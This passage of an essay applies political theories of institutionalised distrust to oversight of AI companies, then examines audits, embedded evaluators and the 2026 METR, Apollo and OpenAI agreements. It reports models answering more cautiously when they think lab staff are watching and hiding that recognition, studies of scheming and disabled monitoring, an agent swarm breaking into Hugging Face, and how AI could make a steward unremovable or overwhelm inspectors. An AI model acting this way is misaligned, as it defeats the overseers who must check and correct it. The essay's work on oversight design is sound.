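Like O'Neill, Alfano and Huijts want people's trust to match the evidence. In *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance*, they argue that groups an institution has neglected or betrayed can reasonably distrust it, and cite the Standing Rock Sioux, who opposed an oil pipeline in the United States. Two groups can therefore reasonably disagree about whether to trust the same steward. D'Cruz notes that someone might distrust a racist police officer in his dealings with her, but not in his dealings with people of his own race.

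Alfano and Huijts list several ways authorities give people good reason to distrust them, and most appear in a Dutch dispute over a plan, involving Shell, to store carbon dioxide underground. Residents had no formal influence, so they protested. Critics claimed that someone had kept a professor's unfavourable report out of the decision. Officials labelled residents' fears emotional and irrational, and information written for the public arrived only late in the project. The debate used technical language and excluded important alternatives from the start.

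The hospital's staff can recognise all of these signs without technical knowledge. They can find out whether an AI company consulted outsiders before deciding on a release, and whether it published its harshest evaluator's report. But a company could also learn to avoid showing the signs. In experiments that Alfano and Huijts describe, people had more trust in decision-makers who had heard both industry and environmental groups. A company could use that finding to win trust, and a consultation held for show might work just as well until people noticed.

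*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) argues that people can have good reason to distrust an AI system that meets every requirement on a list. Its example is a program that predicts illness, which a health insurer uses to raise premiums. A customer may reasonably distrust the program even if independent agencies have certified it, because the insurer profits from overestimating her risk. Her distrust would be reasonable even if the insurer had never done so. This matters for stewardship because a certificate showing that a model works as designed doesn't show what its owner will use it for.

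For Paaßen and colleagues, distrust can be a partly emotional sense that something is wrong, which makes it hard to tell healthy distrust from prejudice. They usefully suggest asking what the distrust is based on. A doctor who rejects a program's diagnosis relies on her experience with the disease. A hospital that doubts an AI company might rely on the company's broken promises, or only on a rumour that a competitor started. The researchers also concede that many people lack the knowledge to distrust well, or have no way to act on their distrust.

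### What distrust costs

Distrustful people tend to read new evidence as support for their view. Govier, quoted by D'Cruz, notes that they often treat even good behaviour as misleading. If outsiders take an AI company's silence as concealment and its disclosures as proof of worse secrets, neither can count in its favour, and the company has little reason to be open. Suppose outsiders punish a disclosed accident as severely as one they uncover themselves, and they uncover one accident in ten. A company that hides its accidents would then face a tenth of the punishment it could expect if it disclosed them all. People who distrust a steward should therefore be able to say what evidence would change their minds, and should punish a company less severely for accidents it discloses than for those they uncover.

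Distrust can also make people less trustworthy. Hawley describes how someone with a reputation for being untrustworthy may lose confidence and access to information, and so become less reliable. D'Cruz adds that a person who can't prove himself whatever he does has less reason to try. At an AI company, the safety staff may be the most exposed to this. If regulators dismiss their honest reports as public relations, managers will see less point in paying for them. Experimenters have directly studied the separate question of whether outside control weakens people's own motives.

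Distrust of a company can offend its employees, and the innocent ones have no easy way to respond. D'Cruz describes a shopper who ostentatiously zips up her bag to show that she isn't stealing, which makes her look more suspicious. An AI company that keeps announcing how responsible it is may also look more suspicious, whether or not it is honest.

People also extend distrust to parties who have done nothing to earn it. According to D'Cruz, the philosopher Karen Jones calls this *spillover* and observes that distrust can persist even after someone sincerely believes the other party is trustworthy. After one developer's accident, the hospital's staff might reject a different developer's genuine warning about a flaw in their software. In wider society, spillover most harms people who are already disadvantaged. The philosopher Laurence Thomas wrote that strangers feared him because he was Black,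 however he dressed or behaved.

Some thinkers reject distrust altogether because of these harms. Gandhi said that we should trust even people we suspect of being our enemies, because "brave people disdain distrust". D'Cruz asks what right we have to be brave on behalf of others who are in more danger than we are. The same question applies to a government that trusts an AI company as a gesture of good faith, since the hospital's patients may be the ones harmed if the government is wrong.

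## How can distrust be built into an institution?

A government that misjudges an AI company may put the hospital's patients at risk, and no amount of study will make its judgement certain. Political writers faced a similar problem with kings and ministers, and many concluded that a constitution should work tolerably even if the people in power don't deserve trust. Rules and offices with this aim are examples of *designed distrust*, which political theorists usually call institutionalised distrust. Someone designing such rules asks what would happen if the AI company's managers tried to hide an accident, and doesn't have to estimate how likely they are to try.

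The political theorist Mark Warren traces liberal democracy to distrust of political and religious authorities, whose discretion liberals wanted to limit. Two eighteenth-century essays explain how to limit it.

### Supposing every man a knave

In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume endorsed a maxim, which he credited to earlier political writers, that anyone designing a constitution should assume that every man is a knave who cares only for his private interest. The designer should then arrange offices so that this interest leads officeholders to serve the public. Otherwise, on this view, people's liberty depends on their rulers' goodwill, which is no security at all. The American founder Alexander Hamilton later borrowed the maxim from Hume.

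Hume endorsed the political maxim that every man must be supposed a knave, though he found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but "false in fact". Designers of institutions can use it as an assumption without believing that it describes officials. Requiring two engineers to approve any copying of a dangerous model doesn't imply that either is a thief, just as putting fire doors in an office doesn't imply that the tenants are arsonists.

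Hume thought that people behave worse in groups than alone. Concern for honour restrains individuals, but a member of a party can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it, and he soon learns to ignore his opponents' complaints. An engineer who would never lie to a friend might therefore keep quiet about an accident if all her colleagues thought silence protected the company.

Hume added that a selfish majority makes a whole assembly act as if it had no honest members. But an honest majority can outvote a few selfish members. Suppose a board has nine directors, each with a 20 per cent chance of voting selfishly, independently of the others. Selfish votes will then form a majority about 2 per cent of the time, rising to about 73 per cent if each director has a 60 per cent chance. Hume's point about honour suggests that directors won't be independent, because they look to each other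 for approval, so a large board may protect outsiders much less than the 2 per cent figure implies.

### Ambition against ambition

James Madison argued in *The Federalist 51*, one of the essays of 1787 and 1788 that defended the proposed American constitution, that written limits on each branch of government would not be enough, so the branches had to keep each other in place. (Hamilton also claimed to have written the essay, but the evidence favours Madison.)

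Madison argued that each branch of government must be able to make its own decisions. Its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and no branch should control another's pay. He allowed other branches to appoint judges, because judges need special qualifications and those with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. Officials also need the legal means to resist the other branches and a personal motive for doing so. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", he wrote, meaning that an official will defend the powers of her office if her own standing depends on them.

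Madison's best-known remark, that government would be unnecessary if men were angels, implies only that people are imperfect. Ahrens (2020) notes in *Democratic Trust and the Limits of Distrust in Democracy* that the *Federalist* essays describe citizens as factious and passionate in some places and as reasonable and virtuous in others. A designer can accept both descriptions, since a system of checks has to work whichever kind of person wins office.

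An AI company's safety team would often fail Madison's test. If the chief executive appoints the team's head and sets its budget, its independence is what Madison called "merely nominal". The head could resist better with a fixed term, a budget the chief executive can't cut, the legal power to delay a release, and a professional reputation that would suffer if an unsafe model got out. Madison also wanted the defence to match the danger of attack, so a check strong enough for an ordinary product may be far too weak for a model worth stealing or seizing. For much the same reason, Coleman's threshold for trusting someone rises with the possible loss.

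Madison called these devices "auxiliary precautions" and regarded the government's dependence on the people as the main control on it. A foreign hospital can't vote the steward out, so it can rely only on the auxiliary precautions.

### Can designed distrust produce trust?

In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (1997), the Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracy encourages trust by institutionalising distrust. Elections, courts and limits on power insure citizens against betrayal. A shopkeeper is more willing to apply for a public contract if she knows she can sue an official who cheats her. Sztompka saw a second paradox in that these safeguards work best when people rarely need them and keep them for serious breaches of trust. If prosecutors charged an AI steward's managers every month, outsiders would hardly feel reassured. But a check that nobody uses may have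 stopped working without anyone noticing, so a steward's overseers need to test the checks even in quiet years.

The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite (1998) observed that the more people trust one another, the more likely someone is to breach that trust. He proposed building distrust deeply into institutions so that people can trust one another as much as possible in daily life. For example, two engineers who must both approve any copying of a model can still be friends, because the rule applies to everyone and neither of them imposed it on the other. This assumes that people don't resent the rule or lose their own motivation to be careful, which experiments can test.

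American experience is a reason not to expect too much from institutional design alone. Ahrens reports that an index of trust in the United States government fell from 49 points in 1958 to 17 in 2016, although the constitutional checks that Madison defended were still in place. This is compatible with Sztompka's view, since he thought that trust also depends on upbringing and a society's history. But Ahrens suggests that checks could themselves spread distrust. When a president vetoes a law that one party's supporters consider essential, they may come to distrust the people who voted for him as well as the president.

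Political scientist Eri Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, distinguishes citizens' distrust of government, which can threaten democracy, from the "liberal distrust" that many consider good for it. An AI steward could be under excellent checks and still be widely disliked. O'Neill would tell the designers to put the steward's conduct before its popularity. Their checks can do some good even if the public never comes to trust the steward.

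### Laux's six principles

Laux's *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023) applied Sztompka's idea to the European Union's AI Act, then still a draft. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Laux doubts that they can do this reliably without help. An overseer may defer too readily to the machine or lack training and time, and an auditor may go easy on a developer to win the next contract. Laux condensed Sztompka's twelve democratic principles for institutionalising distrust into six for human oversight.

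*Justification* means that people with authority must give reasons for it, including evidence that they are competent. Laux takes up a proposal that public bodies defend their use of an algorithm in a written report and test experimentally whether human overseers improve its results. Such tests are easier to judge when the aim is preventing injuries than when it is fairness, because people disagree about what counts as fair.

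*Periodical mandates* keep overseers from becoming dependent on those they oversee. Laux suggests rotating outside auditors, but admits that rotation can leave them without the experience they need to do the job well.

*Collective decisions* guard against corrupt individuals. Laux cites Braithwaite's example of the jury, which has twelve members partly because some might be corruptible. The draft Act required at least two people to confirm a match made by certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Laux argues that if the purpose is better judgement, there should be at least three, since two are usually too few to cancel out each other's errors. Groups can also amplify mistakes, so their voting rules matter.

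*Limited competence of institutions* refers to limits on their powers. Designers should expect institutions to try to expand, and should divide power among them. Dividing power is difficult in AI because other bodies tend to defer to whichever one understands the technology best. Laux therefore wants several oversight bodies with comparable technical skill.

*Justiciability and accountability* let people challenge decisions and hold overseers responsible when they fail, through courts, complaints or appeals. Private firms can also set up appeals. In 2022, for example, Meta's Oversight Board restored a Facebook post that the company's partly automated system had removed.

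*Transparency* applies to the oversight as well as to the AI. A firm may be tempted to pretend that a person is in charge, so Laux wants it to reveal whether human involvement is real and whether the overseers rely on AI. Tests of the overseers' performance should be public and understandable to laypeople.

### Applying the principles to a steward

Laux wrote mainly about people who oversee particular AI systems in public institutions. The table extends his principles to bodies that control dangerous AI.

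| Principle | A firm | A government | An international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | Publish evidence before a release that the safeguards and their overseers work | Explain to legislators with security clearance why the state needs the model and how it tested its controls | Give every member state the same evidence, including those that pay least |
| Periodical mandates | Change outside evaluators every few years, with someone other than the firm choosing them | Let permission to hold the model lapse unless the legislature renews it | Rotate inspectors and limit the director to one term |
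| Collective decisions | Let nobody, including the chief executive, release or copy the model alone | Require officials from separate departments to agree before using it against anyone | Require a large majority that includes states from rival blocs |
| Limited competence | Separate the staff who build the model from those who judge its safety | Bar the agency that runs the model from licensing or investigating itself | Allow the body to store and test models but not to use them against a state |
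| Justiciability and accountability | Accept liability in the courts of the country where harm occurs | Let foreign victims sue despite the immunity that states usually claim | Create a tribunal for individuals, since national courts often can't hear their claims |
| Transparency | Report accidents and say which checks AI carries out | Publish how often it used the model and give cleared legislators the details | Publish votes and inspection findings |

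Braithwaite (1997) noted that people had applied the separation of powers to the state but not to private institutions, and proposed extending it to business. An AI company could give separate offices the powers to build a model, to judge it, and to hear complaints from outsiders. These offices would have little real independence if the chief executive could dismiss all their heads.

Careful drafting can't close one gap in the government column. Madison's rival branches protect a person only if one of them has some reason to take her side, and governments have much less reason to protect people abroad. An allied state could help if it had a vote on the agency's foreign operations, because its officials would lose standing at home if they approved an attack on their own country's hospitals.

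Requiring rival blocs in an international body to agree protects weaker states better than a simple majority would, but it makes decisions harder to reach. Rotation also matters, because inspectors who hope to work for a powerful government later may avoid offending it.

An outside examiner could fairly easily test whether trust in a steward's oversight is justified. The examiner could plant fifty false log entries showing the model entering a hospital's network, without telling the overseers which days to watch. If the overseers found only thirty, the steward could hardly claim that a person would notice a real intrusion. The hospital's staff could understand that result without knowing how the model works.

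### The good master

So far, the reason for checking a steward has been that it might behave badly, so anyone completely sure of its goodness could do without the checks. Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom gives a reason for checks that doesn't depend on suspicion.

Pettit considers a slave whose kind master never punishes him or gives him an unwelcome order. The slave does much as he likes, but only because his master allows it, and the master could change his mind tomorrow without answering to anyone. Pettit calls this *domination*. A person is dominated if someone else has the power to interfere in her choices and she has no control over how that power is used. The slave is therefore unfree even if the master never interferes.

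A kinder master would still be a master, so the remedy is to change the relationship. *Dispersing Power within the State* (Pettit, 2024) traces this remedy to the Roman Republic as the historian Polybius described it. Two consuls shared the highest office, popular assemblies elected the magistrates, and citizens could appeal against officials to any of ten tribunes. This mixture of powers protected Romans from those who ran the state, as the law protected them from one another.

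On this view, a steward dominates the hospital if it could shut down the hospital's systems at will and nobody can check it, even if it never does so. A critic might ask what the hospital has lost if the steward is certain to leave it alone. One answer is that its staff may avoid criticising the steward, as the slave avoids annoying his master. The critic can reply that staff who were certain of being left alone would speak freely. Pettit's view then depends on the claim that living by someone else's permission is bad in itself, which many people accept about slavery, however gentle the master. The hospital can want a check without settling this, because the steward's current managers can't guarantee how their successors will behave.

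### A steward that nobody can remove

A steward's AI could make the steward impossible to remove. Courts, boards and legislatures can restrain powerful people only if other people carry out their decisions. A board can dismiss a chief executive because the staff will stop obeying her. If the company's AI systems did the staff's work and took orders only from her, the board's vote might have no effect.

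Hume thought the House of Commons could have taken all the king's powers one by one, because it controlled the money on which his government depended. It held back, he argued, because its members' interests differed from those of the Commons as a whole. The king could offer individual members jobs and honours, so most of them stood to lose if the Commons took everything. Hume admitted that critics called this influence corruption.

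Engineers, soldiers and clerks can also restrain an AI steward by refusing orders or telling outsiders. A steward that replaced them with AI would remove this internal restraint, perhaps without breaking any law or intending to seize power. On Pettit's account, the steward would dominate people as soon as nobody could remove or check it, even if it did nothing wrong.

The power to remove a steward, like a hostage deposit, has to be in place before the steward becomes too strong to restrain. A government could require outsiders to hold some of the keys needed to run the model, and require the model to follow instructions from whoever lawfully holds an office. It could also rehearse a removal. Once a year, the chief executive and her deputies would lose all access for a week while people chosen by an independent body ran the company. If the replacements couldn't take control during a rehearsal,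 the board would learn this before it needed to dismiss anyone.

Madison called protecting minorities through a power independent of society, such as a hereditary ruler, "a precarious security", because that power might side with the majority against the minority or turn against both. He preferred a society with so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. His objection also applies to giving dangerous AI to a wise guardian who is above politics, such as a neutral international custodian that its member states could no longer overrule.

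### Acting quickly in an emergency

Pettit lists gridlock among the main objections to dispersing power, because every body that can block a decision can also delay it. Ahrens describes how one party's veto can hold up laws that the other considers vital in a public health emergency. With AI, criminals might use a stolen model to attack hospitals while the company's own model could find the flaws they are exploiting. If three bodies must approve the use of the company's model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of answering in time, all three will do so only about 73 per cent of the time.

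The sixteenth-century French jurist Jean Bodin, who defended rule by a single person, argued that a state needs one indivisible source of command. Pettit replies that the final authority can be the whole arrangement of separate bodies working under common rules, much as a university can consist of its colleges. This shows that a divided steward can reach one decision, but not that it can do so quickly.

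A better reply is to use different rules for starting and stopping. Releasing a model or using it against someone could require all three bodies to agree, while any one of them could halt it. If each independently has a 90 per cent chance of acting in time, at least one will order a necessary halt 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each also wrongly orders a halt on 5 per cent of occasions, at least one will do so on about 14 per cent. Madison had similar doubts about giving the executive an absolute veto, which he thought might be used too timidly on ordinary occasions and treacherously abused on extraordinary ones. To limit the harm from wrongful halts, a halt could expire after three days unless a second body confirmed it.

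In some emergencies, the steward will have to use the model quickly. The approving bodies could agree in advance on narrow permissions for these cases, such as using the model to repair software but not to attack anyone, and review each use afterwards. A body other than the steward should declare the emergency, because a dishonest steward would otherwise have a reason to declare one whenever it wanted more power. No list of permissions will cover every case, and a steward that waits for approval in an unforeseen crisis may sometimes let people come to harm. Designers accept this risk because they expect a steward free to act alone to do more harm, but they could be wrong if crises are frequent and abuses rare.

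### Who gets access to the model?

Checking a steward may also put dangerous AI within reach of more people. Suppose each of three organisations has a 2 per cent chance per year of leaking or misusing a model it holds, independently of the others. If all three hold copies so that they can watch each other, instead of only one holding the model, the yearly risk rises from 2 per cent to nearly 6 per cent.

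However, an organisation can have a veto over a model's use without having a copy of the model. If the model runs only when all three organisations supply part of a key, misuse requires all three to fail together, and the risk falls to about one in 125,000 if their failures are independent. The real risk would be much higher, because the organisations might share a security flaw or conspire, but it could still be well below the risk with one holder. Inspectors may also be able to question a model and read its logs without being able to take it away.

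Madison wanted many competing interests, and dividing control over each powerful AI system is a safer way to use his idea than spreading such systems among many firms and states. Where attack is easier than defence, the calculation counts against spreading them, because one knave among the stewards is enough to cause a disaster. Rivals who fear being attacked first may even act sooner than they otherwise would.

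### When AI weakens the checks

Building distrust into institutions worked against kings partly because kings needed other people and couldn't read every letter in the country. But a steward's AI might watch critics, flood inspectors with more reports than they can read, or find the weakest person on a committee. Laux notes that some researchers already think humans cannot oversee automated systems, because organisations usually introduce such systems where they outperform people.

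Overseers can use AI too, and Laux thinks some mixture of human and machine intelligence may be necessary. He wants oversight bodies to have comparable technical skill, which would then include access to comparable systems. But an inspector who uses the steward's model to read the steward's logs is relying on the party under inspection. *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems* (Maggetti, 2026) argues that AI systems have enough agency for people to have relations of trust or distrust with them. A cautious designer would extend Hume's maxim to the inspector's software and assume that it might mislead the inspector. She could compare systems from different suppliers and have people check a random sample of the results.

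Some checks, such as physical barriers, depend less on anyone's cleverness. A model can't send files over a network it isn't connected to, and a guard can keep a room locked without understanding the machine inside. These barriers are useful while the model stays in one place, but to earn money or gain power, the steward will want to connect the model to customers and to its own operations.

If the steward's model is far more capable than anything its overseers have, better committees won't make up the difference. Madison's rule is that the defence should match the danger, so the designers would have to reduce the danger by limiting what the steward may build or connect until the overseers can check it.

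## What can outsiders verify about an AI steward?

Limits on what a steward may build or connect protect the hospital only if someone can check whether the steward follows them. *Verification* means checking a steward's claims against evidence that does not depend on its word. Some claims are much easier to verify than others. Photographs can confirm that a company has built a large data centre, but they can't show what the company's managers intend.

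### Which claims can outsiders check?

Claims about computing power are the easiest to check. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings and electricity and come from suppliers who keep records. If a company lets inspectors in, they can also check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. They do this by comparing the two models' *fingerprints*, short codes that change if anyone alters a model's file. But matching fingerprints don't rule out a stolen copy on a computer that no inspector knows about.

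The public can be unable to verify even a simple fact about an AI company's computing. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. He said it needed the time to improve its security and the model's *alignment*, meaning how closely the model behaves as its developers intend. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The post still accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company disclosed a delay to investors in its share-sale prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. An inspector with access to the company's schedules and computer logs could probably settle the matter in a day.

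Test results are harder to check. An outsider with access to a model can repeat a company's test and compare the results, but those depend on how the tester sets up the test. OpenAI explained in May 2026 that an AI agent's performance can change with the surrounding software, which gives the agent tools and keeps track of its work. It therefore wants evaluation reports to specify which claim the test was meant to examine. If a company reports that its model failed to break into a copy of the hospital's network, but the testers gave the model poor tools, a criminal with better ones might succeed.

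Models may also behave differently for different testers. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the models were supposedly talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were talking to employees of AI laboratories. Some older models revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person. Newer models no longer do this, which makes the problem harder to spot.

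Outsiders rely mostly on evidence from the company itself to check its internal practices, such as whether two engineers approved every copy of the model or whether a worrying result reached the chief executive. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) notes Amodei's admission that although Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages on its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Giving inspectors more documents may not help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a million documents get as little done as auditors with none. He wants auditors to have access mainly to people, who can explain which documents matter.

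Inspectors can only infer intentions. Messages in which managers discuss hiding an accident are strong evidence of bad intentions, but finding none is much weaker evidence of good ones, because people who plan to deceive often avoid writing it down. Future conduct is even harder to verify because it hasn't happened yet. Inspectors can check whether the company has signed a contract to compensate the hospital, or whether an outside body holds one of the keys needed to run the model. Such arrangements make good conduct more likely but do not guarantee it.

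### The four AI Assurance Levels

When auditors approve a company, outsiders need to know how much the auditors could see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four *AI Assurance Levels* to describe this in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company, and their conclusions mainly cover a particular system. At the higher levels, they assume less and examine the whole organisation.

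| Level | What auditors can do | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
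| AAL-3 | Take still fewer of the company's assumptions for granted | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company serious enough to affect the conclusions | Not yet technically or organisationally feasible |

In January 2026, even the best audits could not rule out serious, deliberate deception. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, had reviewed a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. METR received an unredacted copy, a draft of an internal review by Anthropic's staff and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. With this evidence it could judge whether Anthropic's reasoning was sound. But Anthropic supplied all the evidence, so a company that wanted to game such a review could have done so by withholding information.

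Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at whole companies because testing one model can miss the main danger. A model that a company uses internally but never sells can still do harm. They also think audit conclusions should expire, because companies change their models and software so often that a correct finding may mislead within days or weeks. Auditors should state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it when those conditions no longer apply. They could review slow-changing matters such as management at intervals, carry out extra reviews after a release or an accident, and monitor fast-changing systems automatically.

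Auditors with more access may learn company secrets that would be valuable to a thief or a rival. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The company could also let an AI system analyse the material and give the auditors only the results, but the auditors would then have to trust whoever chose and set up the system.

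### How much is a pass worth?

Suppose the hospital's staff are 80 per cent sure that an AI company is trustworthy. Of 100 companies like it, they would expect 80 to be trustworthy and 20 not to be. An audit passes 95 per cent of the trustworthy ones, or 76 companies. If it also passes 40 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, or 8 companies, then 76 of the 84 that pass are trustworthy, and a pass should make the staff about 90 per cent sure. If it instead passes 90 per cent of the untrustworthy ones, or 18 companies, then 76 of the 94 that pass are trustworthy, and a pass should raise the staff's confidence only to about 81 per cent.

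Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If *p* is the initial probability that the steward is trustworthy, *t* the share of trustworthy stewards that pass and *u* the share of untrustworthy ones that pass, the probability after a pass is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*u*).

Both audits pass nearly all the trustworthy companies, but they differ in how many untrustworthy ones they catch, and a company's announcement that it has passed doesn't show this. The difference matters just as much when a company fails. Under the stricter audit, 4 trustworthy and 12 untrustworthy companies fail, so the staff's confidence that a failed company is trustworthy should drop to 25 per cent. Under the easier one, 4 trustworthy and 2 untrustworthy companies fail, so a company that fails is still more likely than not to be trustworthy.

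A small clinic that stands to lose 99 times what it could gain by trusting the company needs to be more than 99 per cent sure of it. A single pass would raise the clinic's confidence from 80 to 99 per cent only if the audit passed fewer than 4 per cent of untrustworthy companies. Passing four audits of the stricter kind would also be enough if their errors were independent, but the errors usually won't be, because a company that hid a log from one auditor will probably hide it from the next. Requiring four passes would also reject nearly one trustworthy company in five.

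Nobody knows these percentages for real audits of AI companies, but auditors could start to estimate them. As an exercise, a company could let a few staff hide a serious fault and see whether the auditors find it. Without such trials, outsiders can still ask what would help a dishonest company pass. Such a company would want to choose which employees the auditors met, keep the audit short, limit it to subjects where it expected to do well, and control what the auditors published.

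### The September pledges

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI companies should improve their models more slowly. He gave as reasons that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. He proposed that AI companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democratic countries agree on standards and limits, and that democracies then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

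An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to non-public models, data and staff. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), Amodei promised such evaluators desks, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. They could speak to employees directly and publish without the company's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but could not remove findings for being unfavourable. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to.

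Amodei was therefore offering evidence about internal practice, about which outsiders had relied almost entirely on the company's word. He also thought that companies could agree more easily on common limits if evaluators could confirm that each was keeping to them. A developer that has agreed to slow down has good reason to doubt that its rivals have slowed down too.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded the same day. He called the commitment "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. He did not define "employee-like", and employees differ a great deal in what they can see.

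On 30 September Apollo Research, an organisation that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, published principles for building assessments around specific claims. An evaluator trying to decide whether a company is safe has no obvious place to stop. A specific claim, such as "our models have not tried to disable our monitoring", is easier to investigate, and readers can see what the evaluator has and hasn't examined. But the company may agree only to assessments it expects to pass.

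Apollo Research also argues that testing the finished model is not enough to detect *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers would reject. It wants outsiders to examine the training too, including earlier versions of the model, the behaviour that training rewarded and how the developer responded to warning signs. A finished model that has learnt to behave well under test would look safe, but an earlier version might have shown signs of scheming.

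### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees now had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, which carries a Reuters report, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic reportedly became more open as the talks went on.

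Under the agreement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions within narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what Anthropic removed. METR's staff cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for other developers, though it generally tries to share such details when there is a strong enough reason. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

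This last detail may be the most valuable to the hospital. An evaluator who can talk to anyone may hear about a problem she would never have known to ask about. A dishonest company could easily prepare five employees to give the same misleading account, but it would find it hard to prepare hundreds.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of outside evaluators, and by mid-October only METR had reached the top one. The others have less freedom. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. At that point SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, was in the lowest tier and was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

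In September, Anthropic announced another partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty would lead the work. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* quotes Anthropic as promising embedded specialists access "comparable to an employee's", with the details still undecided. But a month later, Anthropic described all its partnerships except METR's as being at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. The hospital should therefore ask which evaluator made a finding and on what terms, since "an embedded evaluator checked this" could describe very different investigations.

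### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which have quite different tasks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. OpenAI also presented the programme as part of its commitments under the White House Accord.

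| Assessor | What it examines | Limits on its work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Four months, with agreed claims and models and approved staff |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions | A single training run, with a possible second study of OpenAI's monitoring |
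| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. Its team of six will examine four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for technical or security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, but not because the information is unfavourable. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how redactions affect its conclusions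 and readers' ability to judge them.

Apollo also agreed to publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If the logs are missing and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot publish the story. This protects OpenAI from gossip and mistakes, and a refusal would be a warning to readers, though they would not learn what it was about.

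METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines. It can search the records, question earlier versions of the model and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this examination was less extensive than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. OpenAI and Transluce plan another study in early 2027, which will take about eight weeks and cover how test results affect decisions to release a model. Outsiders could learn more about OpenAI's conduct from that study than from the present one, which concerns the quality of OpenAI's tests.

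### Did OpenAI give employee-like access?

Many AI safety researchers thought that OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's pledge. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None of the four had access to Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would give little reassurance to an engineer who wanted to report her manager.

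Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the research teams. The article contrasts the programme with METR's October standard, under which outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including training code and simulation tools, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions.

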